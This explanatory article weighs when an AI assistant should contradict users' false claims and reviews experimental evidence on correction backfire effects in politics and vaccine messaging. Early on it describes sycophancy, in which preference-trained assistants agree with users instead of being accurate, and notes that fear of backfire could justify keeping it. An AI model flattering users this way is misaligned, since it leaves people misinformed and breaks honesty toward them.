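# When should an AI assistant contradict its users? The evidence on corrections and backfire

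## What is a backfire effect, and why does it matter for AI assistants?

The backfire effect is a proposed reaction to correction in which someone who is told that a factual claim is false ends up believing it more strongly than if nobody had corrected them. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the term in their 2010 paper *When Corrections Fail*, which dealt with news articles and American voters. The same worry applies to AI assistants because people also say false things to them, often while asking about something else.

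Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for ten questions about the early lives of American presidents for a family quiz night. She asks it to go easy on Barack Obama because, she says, he was born in Kenya and her brother-in-law will want to argue about it. Obama was born in Hawaii. In April 2011 he released his long-form Hawaii birth certificate, which Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls an unusually definitive refutation. But the woman has asked only for quiz questions, not where Obama was born.

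The assistant can agree with her, for instance by writing a question whose answer is "Kenya". It can ignore the remark and write ten questions about other presidents. It can ask where she heard it. It can answer correctly without comment, for instance by including the question "Which president was born in Hawaii?" and listing Obama on the answer sheet, which she may or may not notice. Or it can contradict her by writing the quiz and adding a sentence that Obama was born in Hawaii, not Kenya.

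Her phrasing makes it easier to agree than to object. The remark about Kenya is a presupposition, which is information a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. Challenging a presupposition interrupts the conversation, as Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected real messages like hers. One user asked how far to live from 5G towers to avoid radiation. Others stated their false claim outright as background, included it in a personal story, or supported it with a plausible argument. Guo and colleagues also checked by hand a random sample of chats from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, and estimated that roughly one in 500 involves misinformation.

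Most of what users say in passing needs no checking. Du, Kümpel and colleagues note in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* that a model should accept some of the beliefs users express and hold to its prior knowledge against others. An assistant should take the quiz-maker's word about her brother-in-law's temper, which she knows better than it does, but not about where Obama was born.

If corrections backfire, contradicting her would make her surer about Kenya. The accurate reply would then do harm, and letting the remark pass would start to look like the responsible choice. In *Does the "backfire effect" exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asks why anyone should bother to correct people who will only double down. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson,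 Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) observes that people often cite the effect as a reason to leave misinformation alone.

This argument gives AI assistants a reason to avoid contradicting users, which they already tend to do. Developers use preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that human or AI judges prefer, and judges sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy, and a developer who believes that corrections backfire has a respectable reason to leave it in place. Some reasons for restraint are sound. An assistant that disputes true or reasonable remarks is annoying, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. Whether the fear of backfire is also a sound reason depends on the evidence, which is hard to interpret without a few definitions.

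### Misperceptions and corrections

A misperception is a belief about a matter of fact that clear evidence and expert opinion contradict or do not support. This definition follows Nyhan and Reifler, who wanted a standard that would work for live political disputes, where few facts are as clear-cut as the number of votes needed to override a veto. It covers demonstrably false beliefs, such as the belief that Osama bin Laden is still alive, as well as beliefs that merely lack support. Nyhan (2020) argues in *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions* that the definition should include unsupported beliefs because nobody can directly disprove a hidden conspiracy, so a strict test of falsity would miss many dubious claims.

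Someone has to judge whether a belief is a misperception or an interpretation. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces did not find the weapons of mass destruction that the US government had said were there. Some people concluded that Saddam Hussein had hidden or moved them. Gaines and colleagues treated that conclusion as an interpretation of the agreed fact that nobody had found any weapons. Nyhan and Reifler classed it as a misperception, because the Duelfer Report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons programmes, did not support it. An assistant has to make the same judgement whenever a user offers an explanation along with a fact.

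Many misperceptions follow party lines. In a December 2016 poll that Nyhan cites, 62% of Donald Trump's supporters endorsed the baseless claim that millions of illegal votes were cast in that year's election, compared with 25% of Hillary Clinton's supporters. Half of Clinton's supporters endorsed the false claim that Russia had tampered with the vote tallies, compared with 9% of Trump's. Other misperceptions are about equally common on both sides. For example, about one in six supporters of each candidate said the US government had helped plan the September 11 attacks.

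A correction is a message telling someone that a factual claim is false, with or without an explanation. For their 2022 experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues wrote corrections that repeat the claim, label it false, and explain why in two or three sentences that cite a reputable source. One corrects the claim that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mostly meat. Marmite is yeast extract, and vegans can eat it.

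### Four outcomes on one scale

The same experiments asked people to rate their belief in each claim from 0 to 10. Take a group of people who, left alone, would rate the Kenya claim at 7 on average. A correction could leave them in any of these positions (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Belief without the correction | Belief with the correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
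| Full correction | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| Partial correction | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| No change | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Backfire | 7 | 8 | +1 |

Resistance is when a correction leaves a belief unchanged or weakens it too slightly to matter in practice, say from 7 to 6.8. It is easy to confuse with backfire in conversation, since both look like stubbornness. If the quiz-maker resists a correction, the assistant has wasted a sentence and perhaps annoyed her, but a correction that backfires leaves her worse off than if the assistant hadn't corrected her.

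A correction backfires when people end up believing a false claim more than they would have without the correction, so the most important column in the table is the one for belief without it. A group that still rates the claim at 4 after reading the evidence is misinformed, but the correction has helped, because the rating would otherwise have been higher. A correction can also help when belief rises. Suppose people start at 6, a week of partisan television would have moved them to 8, and a correction holds them at 7. Their belief has risen, but it is a point lower than it would have been. If people instead start at 7, would have drifted down to 5 on their own, and stand at 6 after a correction, the correction has backfired, even though a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of the field,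 accepts either the rating before the correction or the rating of people who never received one as a baseline. The earlier rating is only an estimate of what people would have believed without the correction, and it can mislead when beliefs or answers shift on their own.

Continued influence means that people still rely on a false claim in their reasoning after it has been corrected. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, later learns that this was wrong, and still avoids the restaurant despite accepting and remembering the correction. Psychologists usually study this with an invented news story, using a design described in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*. Participants read reports of a warehouse fire.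 One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it and then reads a correction, a second reads about the liquids but gets no correction, and a third never reads about the liquids. All three groups then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. There is continued influence if the corrected group mentions the liquids more often than the group that never read about them. There is a backfire effect only if the corrected group mentions them more often than the group that read the claim without a correction. A correction can easily do a good deal of good without fully removing a claim's influence.

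### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A factual belief concerns how things are. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a politician or a policy, and a value is a broader standard for judging what matters. Nyhan and Reifler describe an earlier experiment in which students said how much of the national budget goes to welfare and how much should. Budget tables can answer only the first question, so someone can learn the true share and still want the same cuts as before.

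Corrections may therefore change beliefs without changing attitudes or values. The quiz-maker could accept that Obama was born in Hawaii and still dislike him just as much. She might find a new reason to dislike him, or decide that his birthplace never mattered much. Nyhan describes a related pattern, in which people accept a fact but assign blame for it in a way that suits their politics. The correction would count as a failure only if it was meant to change her politics rather than her belief about his birthplace. Changing her politics is a much larger aim and, for an AI assistant, a more questionable one.

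The distinction also matters for reading the literature, because researchers use "backfire" for several kinds of outcome. In the 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues sort the measures into agreement with a claim, intentions to act, and use of the false information when drawing inferences. A parent may become more confident that a vaccine is safe but less willing to have a child vaccinated. Under the definition used here, a result is a backfire only if a belief moves the wrong way. Some researchers write "boomerang effect" or "backlash" instead, though "backlash" often refers to attitudes.

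### Two proposed mechanisms

Worldview backfire is said to occur because the correction threatens a person's political or moral outlook. The idea rests on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. People scrutinise unwelcome information harder than welcome information, partly by thinking up objections. When told about the birth certificate, the quiz-maker might recall a rumour that it was forged, then an article about Obama's Kenyan father, then a politician she trusts who had doubts. She began with one half-remembered reason for her belief and now has several fresh in mind, so she gives a higher number when asked again. On this account, resistance and backfire come from the same process and differ in how vigorously she argues back. Nyhan and Reifler expected backfire only in people whose politics fit the false claim, since a centrist or an opponent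 has nothing to defend. They also accepted that enough clear evidence should eventually persuade even a reluctant reader.

Familiarity backfire is the hypothesis that repeating a false claim in order to correct it makes people believe it more, even if they have no stake in the matter. It builds on the illusory truth effect, which is that people tend to judge a statement they have met before as truer than a new one. That effect concerns repetition without a correction, but a correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies. For example, "The COVID-19 vaccine will not alter your DNA" mentions the vaccine and altered DNA together again, and the added familiarity might outweigh the denial. If so, the danger should be greatest after a delay of days or weeks, and for claims the reader had never heard before, because one mention adds most to their familiarity.

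Each mechanism would call for a different reply to the quiz-maker. To avoid familiarity backfire, the assistant would do best to use the question about Hawaii and not mention Kenya. Leaving out Kenya would not prevent worldview backfire, because the unwelcome fact itself provokes the reaction, however the assistant phrases it.

### How an experiment can detect backfire

Researchers use randomised survey experiments to measure the effect of a correction, because they can't observe the same person both with and without it. They recruit several hundred people or more and randomly choose who reads a correction. The rest form the control group, which reads nothing on the subject or something unrelated, and everyone then rates the claim. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, politics and prior belief, so the control group's ratings show what the corrected group would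 have believed without the correction. Some experiments also collect ratings beforehand, so the control group also shows how much ratings change without a correction.

The comparison yields an average, which can hide opposite reactions. If half the participants are conservatives whose belief rises from 7 to 8 after a correction, and half are liberals whose belief falls from 3 to 1, the average drops from 5 to 4.5 and the correction looks modestly successful. Claims of worldview backfire therefore usually concern a subgroup effect, the effect of the correction among one kind of person. Nyhan and Reifler wrote theirs as β₁ + β₃ × ideology, where β₁ is the effect on someone whose ideology scores zero and β₃ is how much that effect changes with each point to the right. If ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), β₁ is −1 and β₃ is 0.5, then the correction lowers belief by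 2.5 points among the very liberal and by 1 point among centrists, but raises it by half a point among the very conservative. That rise is a backfire, whereas an effect of about zero among the very conservative would be resistance.

Subgroup results call for more caution than overall ones. A subgroup is smaller than the whole sample, so a few odd answers can shift its average more easily. Researchers can also divide people in many ways, such as by party, knowledge, or how much they care about the issue. A researcher who tests twenty subgroups, accepting the usual one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm in each test, should expect about one apparent effect even if the correction did nothing. A backfire in a subgroup is much stronger evidence if the researchers named that subgroup before seeing the data than if they came across it afterwards.

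## What did the original backfire studies find?

Nyhan and Reifler ran their experiments in autumn 2005 and spring 2006 on undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part online for course credit. Each student read a short mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim. For some students, chosen at random, the article then corrected the claim. The students then rated their agreement with the claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did not rate it beforehand, because Nyhan and Reifler thought people would stick close to their first answer, which would hide both successful corrections and backfires. The correction was part of the article because voters usually see corrections in news stories, alongside the claim and in less than definitive form.

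### The first Iraq experiment

The first article, under an Associated Press dateline, covered a campaign stop by President George W. Bush in October 2004. It quoted a real line from Bush's speech about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which suggests that he had some. The corrected version added a paragraph on the Duelfer Report, which had concluded that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles or production programme when it was invaded. Students then rated the statement that Iraq had both the stockpiles and the programme, but Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived.

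Across all 130 students, the correction made no measurable difference. But among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who read the uncorrected article. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

Agreement among conservatives doubled, but there were only 33 of them. Only two splits of the group fit those percentages. Either 6 of 19 agreed without the correction and 9 of 14 with it, or 7 of 22 agreed without it and 7 of 11 with it. At the uncorrected rate, about four of the corrected conservatives would have agreed anyway, so the difference is four or five students. If the correction had no effect, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still appear about one time in ten in a group this small.

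Nyhan and Reifler's stronger evidence is a regression, an equation fitted to the answers of all 130 students that uses the whole five-point scale:

Agreement = 3.156 + 0.240 × correction + 0.199 × ideology + 0.359 × correction × ideology − 1.081 × knowledge + 0.271 × mortality

Correction equals 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest. Ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative), and knowledge is a score on five factual questions about politics. The last term marks students who had first written about their own death. Nyhan and Reifler included it to test whether fear of death after September 11 made people keep believing the weapons claim, and they found no significant evidence that it did.

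Adding the two terms that contain the correction gives its effect on agreement, 0.240 + 0.359 × ideology. The correction lowered agreement by an estimated 0.84 points for a strongly liberal student (0.240 − 1.077) and raised it by 1.32 points for a strongly conservative one (0.240 + 1.077). The interaction coefficient, 0.359, is nearly three times its standard error of 0.127, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But the equation assumes that the effect changes by the same amount with every step to the right, so its estimate for strong conservatives rests partly on the answers of liberals and centrists.

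Distrust of the press doesn't easily explain the rise. Both groups read the same quotation from Bush, and conservatives who simply disbelieved the reporter could have ignored the extra paragraph and answered like the conservatives who never saw it.

### The second round

In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tested three more corrections on 197 students. One used a simpler version of the Iraq article. Another dealt with Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, which most economists who had studied the question rejected. The third dealt with the claim that Bush had banned stem-cell research, which Nyhan and Reifler expected liberals to believe. In fact he had restricted federal funding but not private research.

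Each experiment again gives an equation for the correction's effect. The table shows the calculated effects for three kinds of student, with the first Iraq experiment included for comparison. A positive number means the correction raised agreement with the false claim.

| Experiment | Effect of the correction | Strongly liberal (−3) | Centrist (0) | Strongly conservative (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
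| Iraq, 2005 | 0.240 + 0.359 × ideology | −0.84 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| Iraq, 2006 | −0.157 − 0.258 × ideology | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
| Tax cuts | 0.148 + 0.198 × ideology | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Stem cells | −0.395 − 0.166 × ideology | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |

This time the Iraq result reversed, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggest three possible reasons: the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its case for the war, conservatives may have cared less about Iraq than they had the previous autumn, and the new statement was simpler and did not mention Saddam hiding anything. The correction still failed among the eight conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Nyhan and Reifler thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, and they say that it pushes the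 data to the limit.

The +0.62 for strong liberals in the same row also looks like a backfire, though liberals had no obvious reason to defend the claim. Nyhan and Reifler noticed a similar significant rise among liberals who had not put Iraq first, but discounted it because a direct comparison of liberals who had and had not read the correction showed no clear difference. A straight line that fits a large drop at one end can imply a rise at the other even if there was none, so the equations' estimates need checking against the plain percentages.

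For tax cuts, the percentages do match the equation. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed that the cuts had raised revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw one. If half of the 60 saw the correction, the difference is about nine people. The correction was dense. It reported that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003 before rebounding slightly, and it opened by acknowledging "the recent increases", so a reader who wanted to keep believing Bush could have found some support in it.

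The stem-cell correction worked on centrists and conservatives but met resistance from liberals, for whom the +0.10 in the table is not significantly different from zero. Nyhan and Reifler had predicted that corrections would fail among people inclined to believe a claim and would backfire in some cases. They didn't specify which cases, so the stem-cell and tax-cut results both fitted their predictions, though the second Iraq result did not.

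The paper mentions a fifth experiment only in a footnote. It tested a correction of the claim, from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, that the oil company Unocal's wish for a gas pipeline was behind the war in Afghanistan, and found no significant effect. Nyhan later counted two backfires in five studies.

The second round also tested whether conservatives were reacting to a newspaper they saw as hostile. Half the articles were labeled as coming from the New York Times and half from FoxNews.com, and the label did not significantly change the effect of the corrections. The label appeared only at the top of the page, so some students may have paid it little attention.

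### Where the counterarguing explanation came from

Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that arguing against an unwelcome fact leaves people with more reasons in mind for their original view. They took this idea from earlier work by the political scientists Lodge and Taber. The 2010 experiments couldn't show this happening, because students rated the claims without reporting what they had thought while reading. Nyhan and Reifler say only that their results are consistent with the explanation.

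*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) provides direct evidence for the first step. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Whether this arguing leaves people surer than before is a separate question, for which the usual reference is a study of the death penalty.

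Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) picked 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views, 24 in favour of capital punishment and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. For each study, the student first read a card with only the result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read a card describing the study's methods and other people's criticisms of them, judged how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining those judgements, and rated the change in their views again.

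Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that favoured deterrence at 1.5 and the opposing study at −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave the study that favoured deterrence the lower score, −2.1 against −0.3. After reading everything, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Earlier, when students had seen only a study's result, both sides reported moving towards the death penalty if it found deterrence and away if it found none. They diverged once they had methods to criticise, which is consistent with the idea that people argue themselves into a stronger position.

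But these numbers are the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may well feel more opposed to its conclusion, yet answer the original question the same way as before. The experiment also had no control group that read neither study. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern of self-reported change. They add that no replication comparing people's ratings before and after the evidence has found the two sides moving apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) are a little less categorical, calling a real shift from a moderate to a more extreme view infrequent.

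Lord and colleagues had students read mixed evidence on a disputed question. They weren't studying corrections either, and nobody told the students that they had a fact wrong. The study supports the claim that people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, but it only weakly supports the claim that a plain correction will push them in the opposite direction.

### Two vaccine studies

The next two well-known results concern vaccines, and in both the corrections reduced the false belief. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,759 American parents in 2011. Some read material from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, explaining that evidence does not link the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. A control group read about bird feeding. The correction lowered agreement that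 some vaccines cause autism in healthy children. But among the third of parents who viewed vaccines least favourably, an estimated 45% of those who read the correction said they would be very likely to give a future child the MMR vaccine, compared with 70% of the control group.

The same study tested messages about the dangers of the diseases, and two of those did increase false beliefs, though neither was a correction. Photographs of sick children raised belief in the autism link, and a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles raised the expectation of serious side effects.

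*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) found much the same with 1,000 American adults and the myth that a flu vaccine can give you flu. About a quarter of the sample was very or extremely concerned about vaccine side effects. In that group, 70% of those who saw no correction believed the myth, compared with 51% of those who saw one. But the share likely to get vaccinated was also lower with the correction, at 27% compared with 46%. Among the less worried majority, the correction also reduced belief in the myth, and it did not significantly change intentions to get vaccinated. The survey had three versions, so the drop in intentions is based on about 80 worried people per version.

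Nyhan and colleagues call the fall in intentions to vaccinate a backfire, although beliefs became more accurate. They explain it as another form of counterarguing, in which worried people who lose one objection to a vaccine think of others. Neither study measured those thoughts or checked who was later vaccinated. If the pattern is real, an assistant that tells a nervous parent that vaccines don't cause autism leaves the parent better informed but possibly less willing to vaccinate. Agreeing with the parent would leave them misinformed, so the assistant would instead have reason to take care over what else it says.

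### The flyer behind familiarity backfire

Familiarity backfire became well known through a CDC flyer that listed "facts" and "myths" about the flu vaccine. Schwarz and colleagues (2007) describe an experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz in which people read this flyer, a version containing only the facts, or no flyer, and answered questions either immediately or 30 minutes later. Readers of the original flyer mistook 4% of the myths for facts when they answered immediately and 15% when they answered after 30 minutes. They mistook about 2% of the facts for myths at both times. This pattern suggests that the readers had forgotten which statements the flyer labelled false and were relying on what sounded familiar.

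However, the 4% and the 15% both come from people who had read the flyer. Schwarz and colleagues give no figure for people who had never seen it, so the results show that its benefit faded quickly, but not that it backfired on belief. For attitudes and intentions, they did compare readers with people who had read nothing. After half an hour, readers of the myths-and-facts flyer viewed vaccination less favourably than that group and were less inclined to get vaccinated, whereas the facts-only flyer still helped. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that it is usually safer to leave myths out and repeat only the facts.

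They also describe a 2005 experiment in which younger and older adults saw health claims, such as "Shark cartilage is good for your arthritis", once or three times, labeled true or false. Three days later, older adults mistook 29% of the false claims for true after one warning and 40% after three. Here the extra warnings do seem to have harmed the older group, but younger adults made fewer mistakes after three warnings than after one.

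### How the press reported the findings

Some press accounts claimed more than this. Shankar Vedantam's September 2007 Washington Post story, *Persistence of Myths Could Alter Public Policy Approach*, reported that older people who read the CDC flyer misremembered 28% of its false statements as true within 30 minutes, and 40% after three days. Those figures match the results for older adults in the shark-cartilage experiment. The flyer experiment found 15%, and its trial registration set an upper age limit of 26. Vedantam also suggested that efforts to debunk the idea that Saddam Hussein helped plan the September 11 attacks might be keeping it alive, but acknowledged later in the story that nobody had tested this.

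ABC News also overstated the 2010 paper's findings. In a summary that Nyhan cites, it wrote that facts that contradict our beliefs are "either ignored or twisted to support our positions". But conservatives in the second Iraq experiment read such a fact and shifted their views towards it.

Medical researchers sometimes went beyond the evidence in a similar way. Infection Control Today, a trade publication, quotes the paediatrician Melissa Stockwell as saying that information meant to disprove vaccine myths "in some cases, only reinforces parents' beliefs about vaccination". In both vaccine studies, the correction weakened the false belief, but the intention to vaccinate fell among the most worried participants. Stockwell was announcing a randomised trial in which a simple pamphlet about flu, handed to parents in the waiting room, increased the number of children who got the vaccine.

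## Did larger studies find the same effect?

The first Iraq result depended on 33 conservative students, so it needed a larger test. Around the 2016 American presidential election, political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran the same kind of experiment with thousands of people and many more claims. Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to learn which issues produce a backfire among liberals and which among conservatives.

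### Fifty-two political issues

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016; final journal version 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants read a misleading statement by a politician, and some, chosen at random, also read a correction. Everyone then rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 to 5.

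The topics included abortion, gun violence and illegal immigration, where backfire seemed most likely. In one statement, Hillary Clinton spoke of an epidemic of gun violence, which implied, without literally claiming, that gun violence was rising. The correction was that it had fallen by about half in 20 years. Wood and Porter thought people might defend a politician on their own side most fiercely when the correction addressed something the politician had only implied. They tested corrections of literal claims separately, and people responded in the same way.

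Liberals moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to the paper as quoted in Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). That is 44, 50 and 43 of the 52 issues. On the rest, the correction made no clear difference, and no group moved significantly the wrong way on any issue. If corrections did nothing, chance alone should have produced about four apparent backfires in the 156 comparisons (three groups on 52 issues), so finding none suggests that most of the real effects were clearly towards the facts.

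The corrections rarely changed people's minds completely, though. On one item about crime, staunch conservatives' ratings dropped from about 3.5 to about 3 on the five-point scale. Wood told Poynter that people most readily accepted corrections that contradicted the other side.

An earlier draft of the paper, from August 2016, covered 36 issues and 8,100 people and reported a backfire on one issue, Iraq's weapons. Wood said the backfire appeared with "a convoluted survey item" but not with a simpler one. The 2005 statement, with its extra clause about Saddam hiding or destroying the weapons, fits that description. A conservative who has just read that Iraq had no weapons might agree with the statement more readily because that clause offers a way to explain the news. Nyhan and Reifler had dropped the part about hiding in 2006, and their backfire disappeared too.

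The abstract of the final version omits the exception and states that no correction triggered backfire. The two versions are compatible if backfire counts only when it persists after the question is worded more simply. A stricter reader would say that one issue did produce backfire under one wording of the question.

Nyhan and Reifler welcomed the challenge and joined Porter and Wood for another study, published in 2020. Participants read a news article about Donald Trump's speech at the 2016 Republican convention, which portrayed crime as out of control. Some versions of the article included FBI statistics showing that crime had fallen dramatically over the long term. Among Trump's supporters, 77% of those who read the article without the statistics thought crime had risen over the previous ten years, compared with 45% of those who saw them. Among Clinton's supporters, the figures were 43%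 and 32%. The statistics made a bigger difference among Trump's supporters, who had more reason to defend his claim, though they liked him no less afterwards.

The flu vaccine backfire also failed to replicate when Haglin (2017) repeated Nyhan and Reifler's experiment as part of a larger study, *The limitations of the backfire effect*. The original backfire was a fall in the intention to vaccinate, not a rise in false belief.

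### What an experiment can and cannot rule out

Results like these show that backfire is hard to find, which is not quite the same as showing that it never happens. Guess and Coppock set out the difference formally in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. They imagine the three answers that a person, *i*, would give to the same question in three situations: after reading evidence for a claim, Yᵢ(pos), after reading nothing relevant, Yᵢ(control), and after reading evidence against it, Yᵢ(neg). Statisticians call these potential outcomes, since only one of them ever comes about. The effects of the information are then:

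τᵢ,pos = Yᵢ(pos) − Yᵢ(control)

τᵢ,neg = Yᵢ(neg) − Yᵢ(control)

Backlash occurs when evidence moves a person's belief in the opposite direction to the one it supports, so that τᵢ,pos is below zero or τᵢ,neg is above zero. A correction is evidence against a claim, so its effect is τᵢ,neg. If the quiz-maker would rate the Kenya claim at 7 without a correction and at 8 after one, she shows backlash, with a τᵢ,neg of +1.

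An experiment can estimate only the average effect of a correction on belief, for everyone or for a subgroup. If the correction raises average belief in the false claim, at least some people must have come to believe it more. Some people may also believe it more even when the average falls, but splitting the sample reveals them only if the researcher happens to choose subgroups that separate them from the rest.

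Guess and Coppock also compare how widely the answers vary. A mixture of rises and falls would spread them out, but so would a mixture of large and small falls, so a wider spread is only weak evidence of backlash. They suggest that backlash may have gained its reputation partly because a study that finds it supports a clear conclusion, while a study that doesn't find it leaves the question open.

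### Guns, wages and the death penalty

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that gave people evidence and arguments, not corrections, and mostly measured opinions about policy. They asked for those opinions in advance so they could see how supporters and opponents of a policy each reacted to unwelcome information.

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article that linked gun laws to fewer or more gun deaths and assaults, or saw no information. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos, which argued for an increase, argued against one, took opposite sides, or covered dull details of state law. The death penalty experiment, with 686 people, adapted the 1979 study by Lord and colleagues. Everyone read two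 invented research reports, but this time the reports could both favour deterrence, both oppose it, or be mixed or inconclusive, and participants stated their views directly before and after. The participant counts for the minimum wage and death penalty experiments come from the *Errata* on Coppock's website. The minimum wage ratings below also come from there, because the journal had printed the wrong table.

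| Outcome | Supporters shown opposing information | Opponents shown favourable information |
|---|---|---|
| Gun policy index | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Share backing stricter gun laws | −7 points | +2 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | −$1.70 | +$0.60 |
| Support for raising it (1 to 7) | −0.48 | +0.77 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7), per report | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Belief that it deters crime (1 to 7), per report | −0.36 | +0.31 |

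Backlash would appear as a positive number in the middle column or a negative one in the right column. The only such number is the +0.04 at the top, which is smaller than its margin of error. Including the effects of welcome information, 23 of the 24 estimates showed opinion moving in the direction the information supported, and 11 were statistically significant. Opinions on guns hardly moved, perhaps because people had already heard so much about the subject over the previous ten days. Only supporters of stricter laws softened their views, although Guess and Coppock had not registered that test in advance.

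The death penalty results contradict much of the 1979 conclusion. Replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents. Support for the penalty itself rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The 118 people in this experiment who saw mixed evidence described themselves as moving further apart, just as the Stanford students had. When Guess and Coppock surveyed the minimum wage and death penalty participants again at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but not reversed.

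Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, concludes from dozens of such comparisons that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. The evidence is stronger for the shared direction than for the equal amounts. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) describes an online experiment in which openly partisan fact-checkers reduced false beliefs without backfire, and did so more effectively when the false claim suited the reader's politics. This seems at odds with Wood's remark about people enjoying corrections of the other side. One possible reason is that people who already reject a claim have little belief in it left to lose.

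### Does repeating the myth do harm?

The evidence for familiarity backfire was weak from the start. Schwarz and colleagues reported that the myths-and-facts flyer in the unpublished flu experiment harmed both attitudes and intentions, but Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who host a podcast, found what looks like a near-final draft with weaker results in an internet archive. In that draft, people who had read the flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 3.2 out of 9, and people who had read nothing rated theirs at 3.1. Flyer readers rated the vaccine's importance at 3, against 4 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later draft may have had different results, but nobody has produced one.

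Other psychologists have since tried the same flyer. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes a study in which Cameron and colleagues measured people's knowledge a week after they read various flu materials. All of the materials reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts format did best and the facts-only format did worst, the opposite of what the advice to leave out myths would predict. Swire and colleagues looked for the effect in older adults, the age group in which the shark-cartilage experiment had tested it, and measured their beliefs for up to three weeks. Belief in the corrected claims always stayed below its starting level.

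Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments, with 1,718 people in total, on the remaining case, claims that people first meet in the correction itself. They chose obscure claims and made the corrections as bare as possible, just the claim with a red cross and the word "FALSE", so that readers would have little to remember except the claim. Some participants saw only the claims, some only the corrections, some both and some neither. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, statements that would follow if the claims were true. The table gives the average scores for false claims in the first two experiments. Higher scores mean more reliance on the claim.

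| What people saw | Experiment 1, after a week | Experiment 2, at once | Experiment 2, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.06 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Claim only | 5.31 | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Correction only | 5.40 | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| Claim and correction | 5.04 | 3.49 | 4.98 |

(The "neither" group in Experiment 2 answered only once.)

In the first experiment, people who had seen only the correction scored 0.34 points higher than people who had seen nothing, a small but statistically significant backfire. When the same participants rated the claims directly, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, 4.39 and 4.38. The second experiment, with 939 people compared with 371 in the first, did not find the backfire. Ecker and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that it is safe to repeat a false claim to correct it.

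The table also shows that, after a week, people who had read a bare "FALSE" were no better off than people who had never heard of the claim, although they were better off than people who had seen the claim without a correction.

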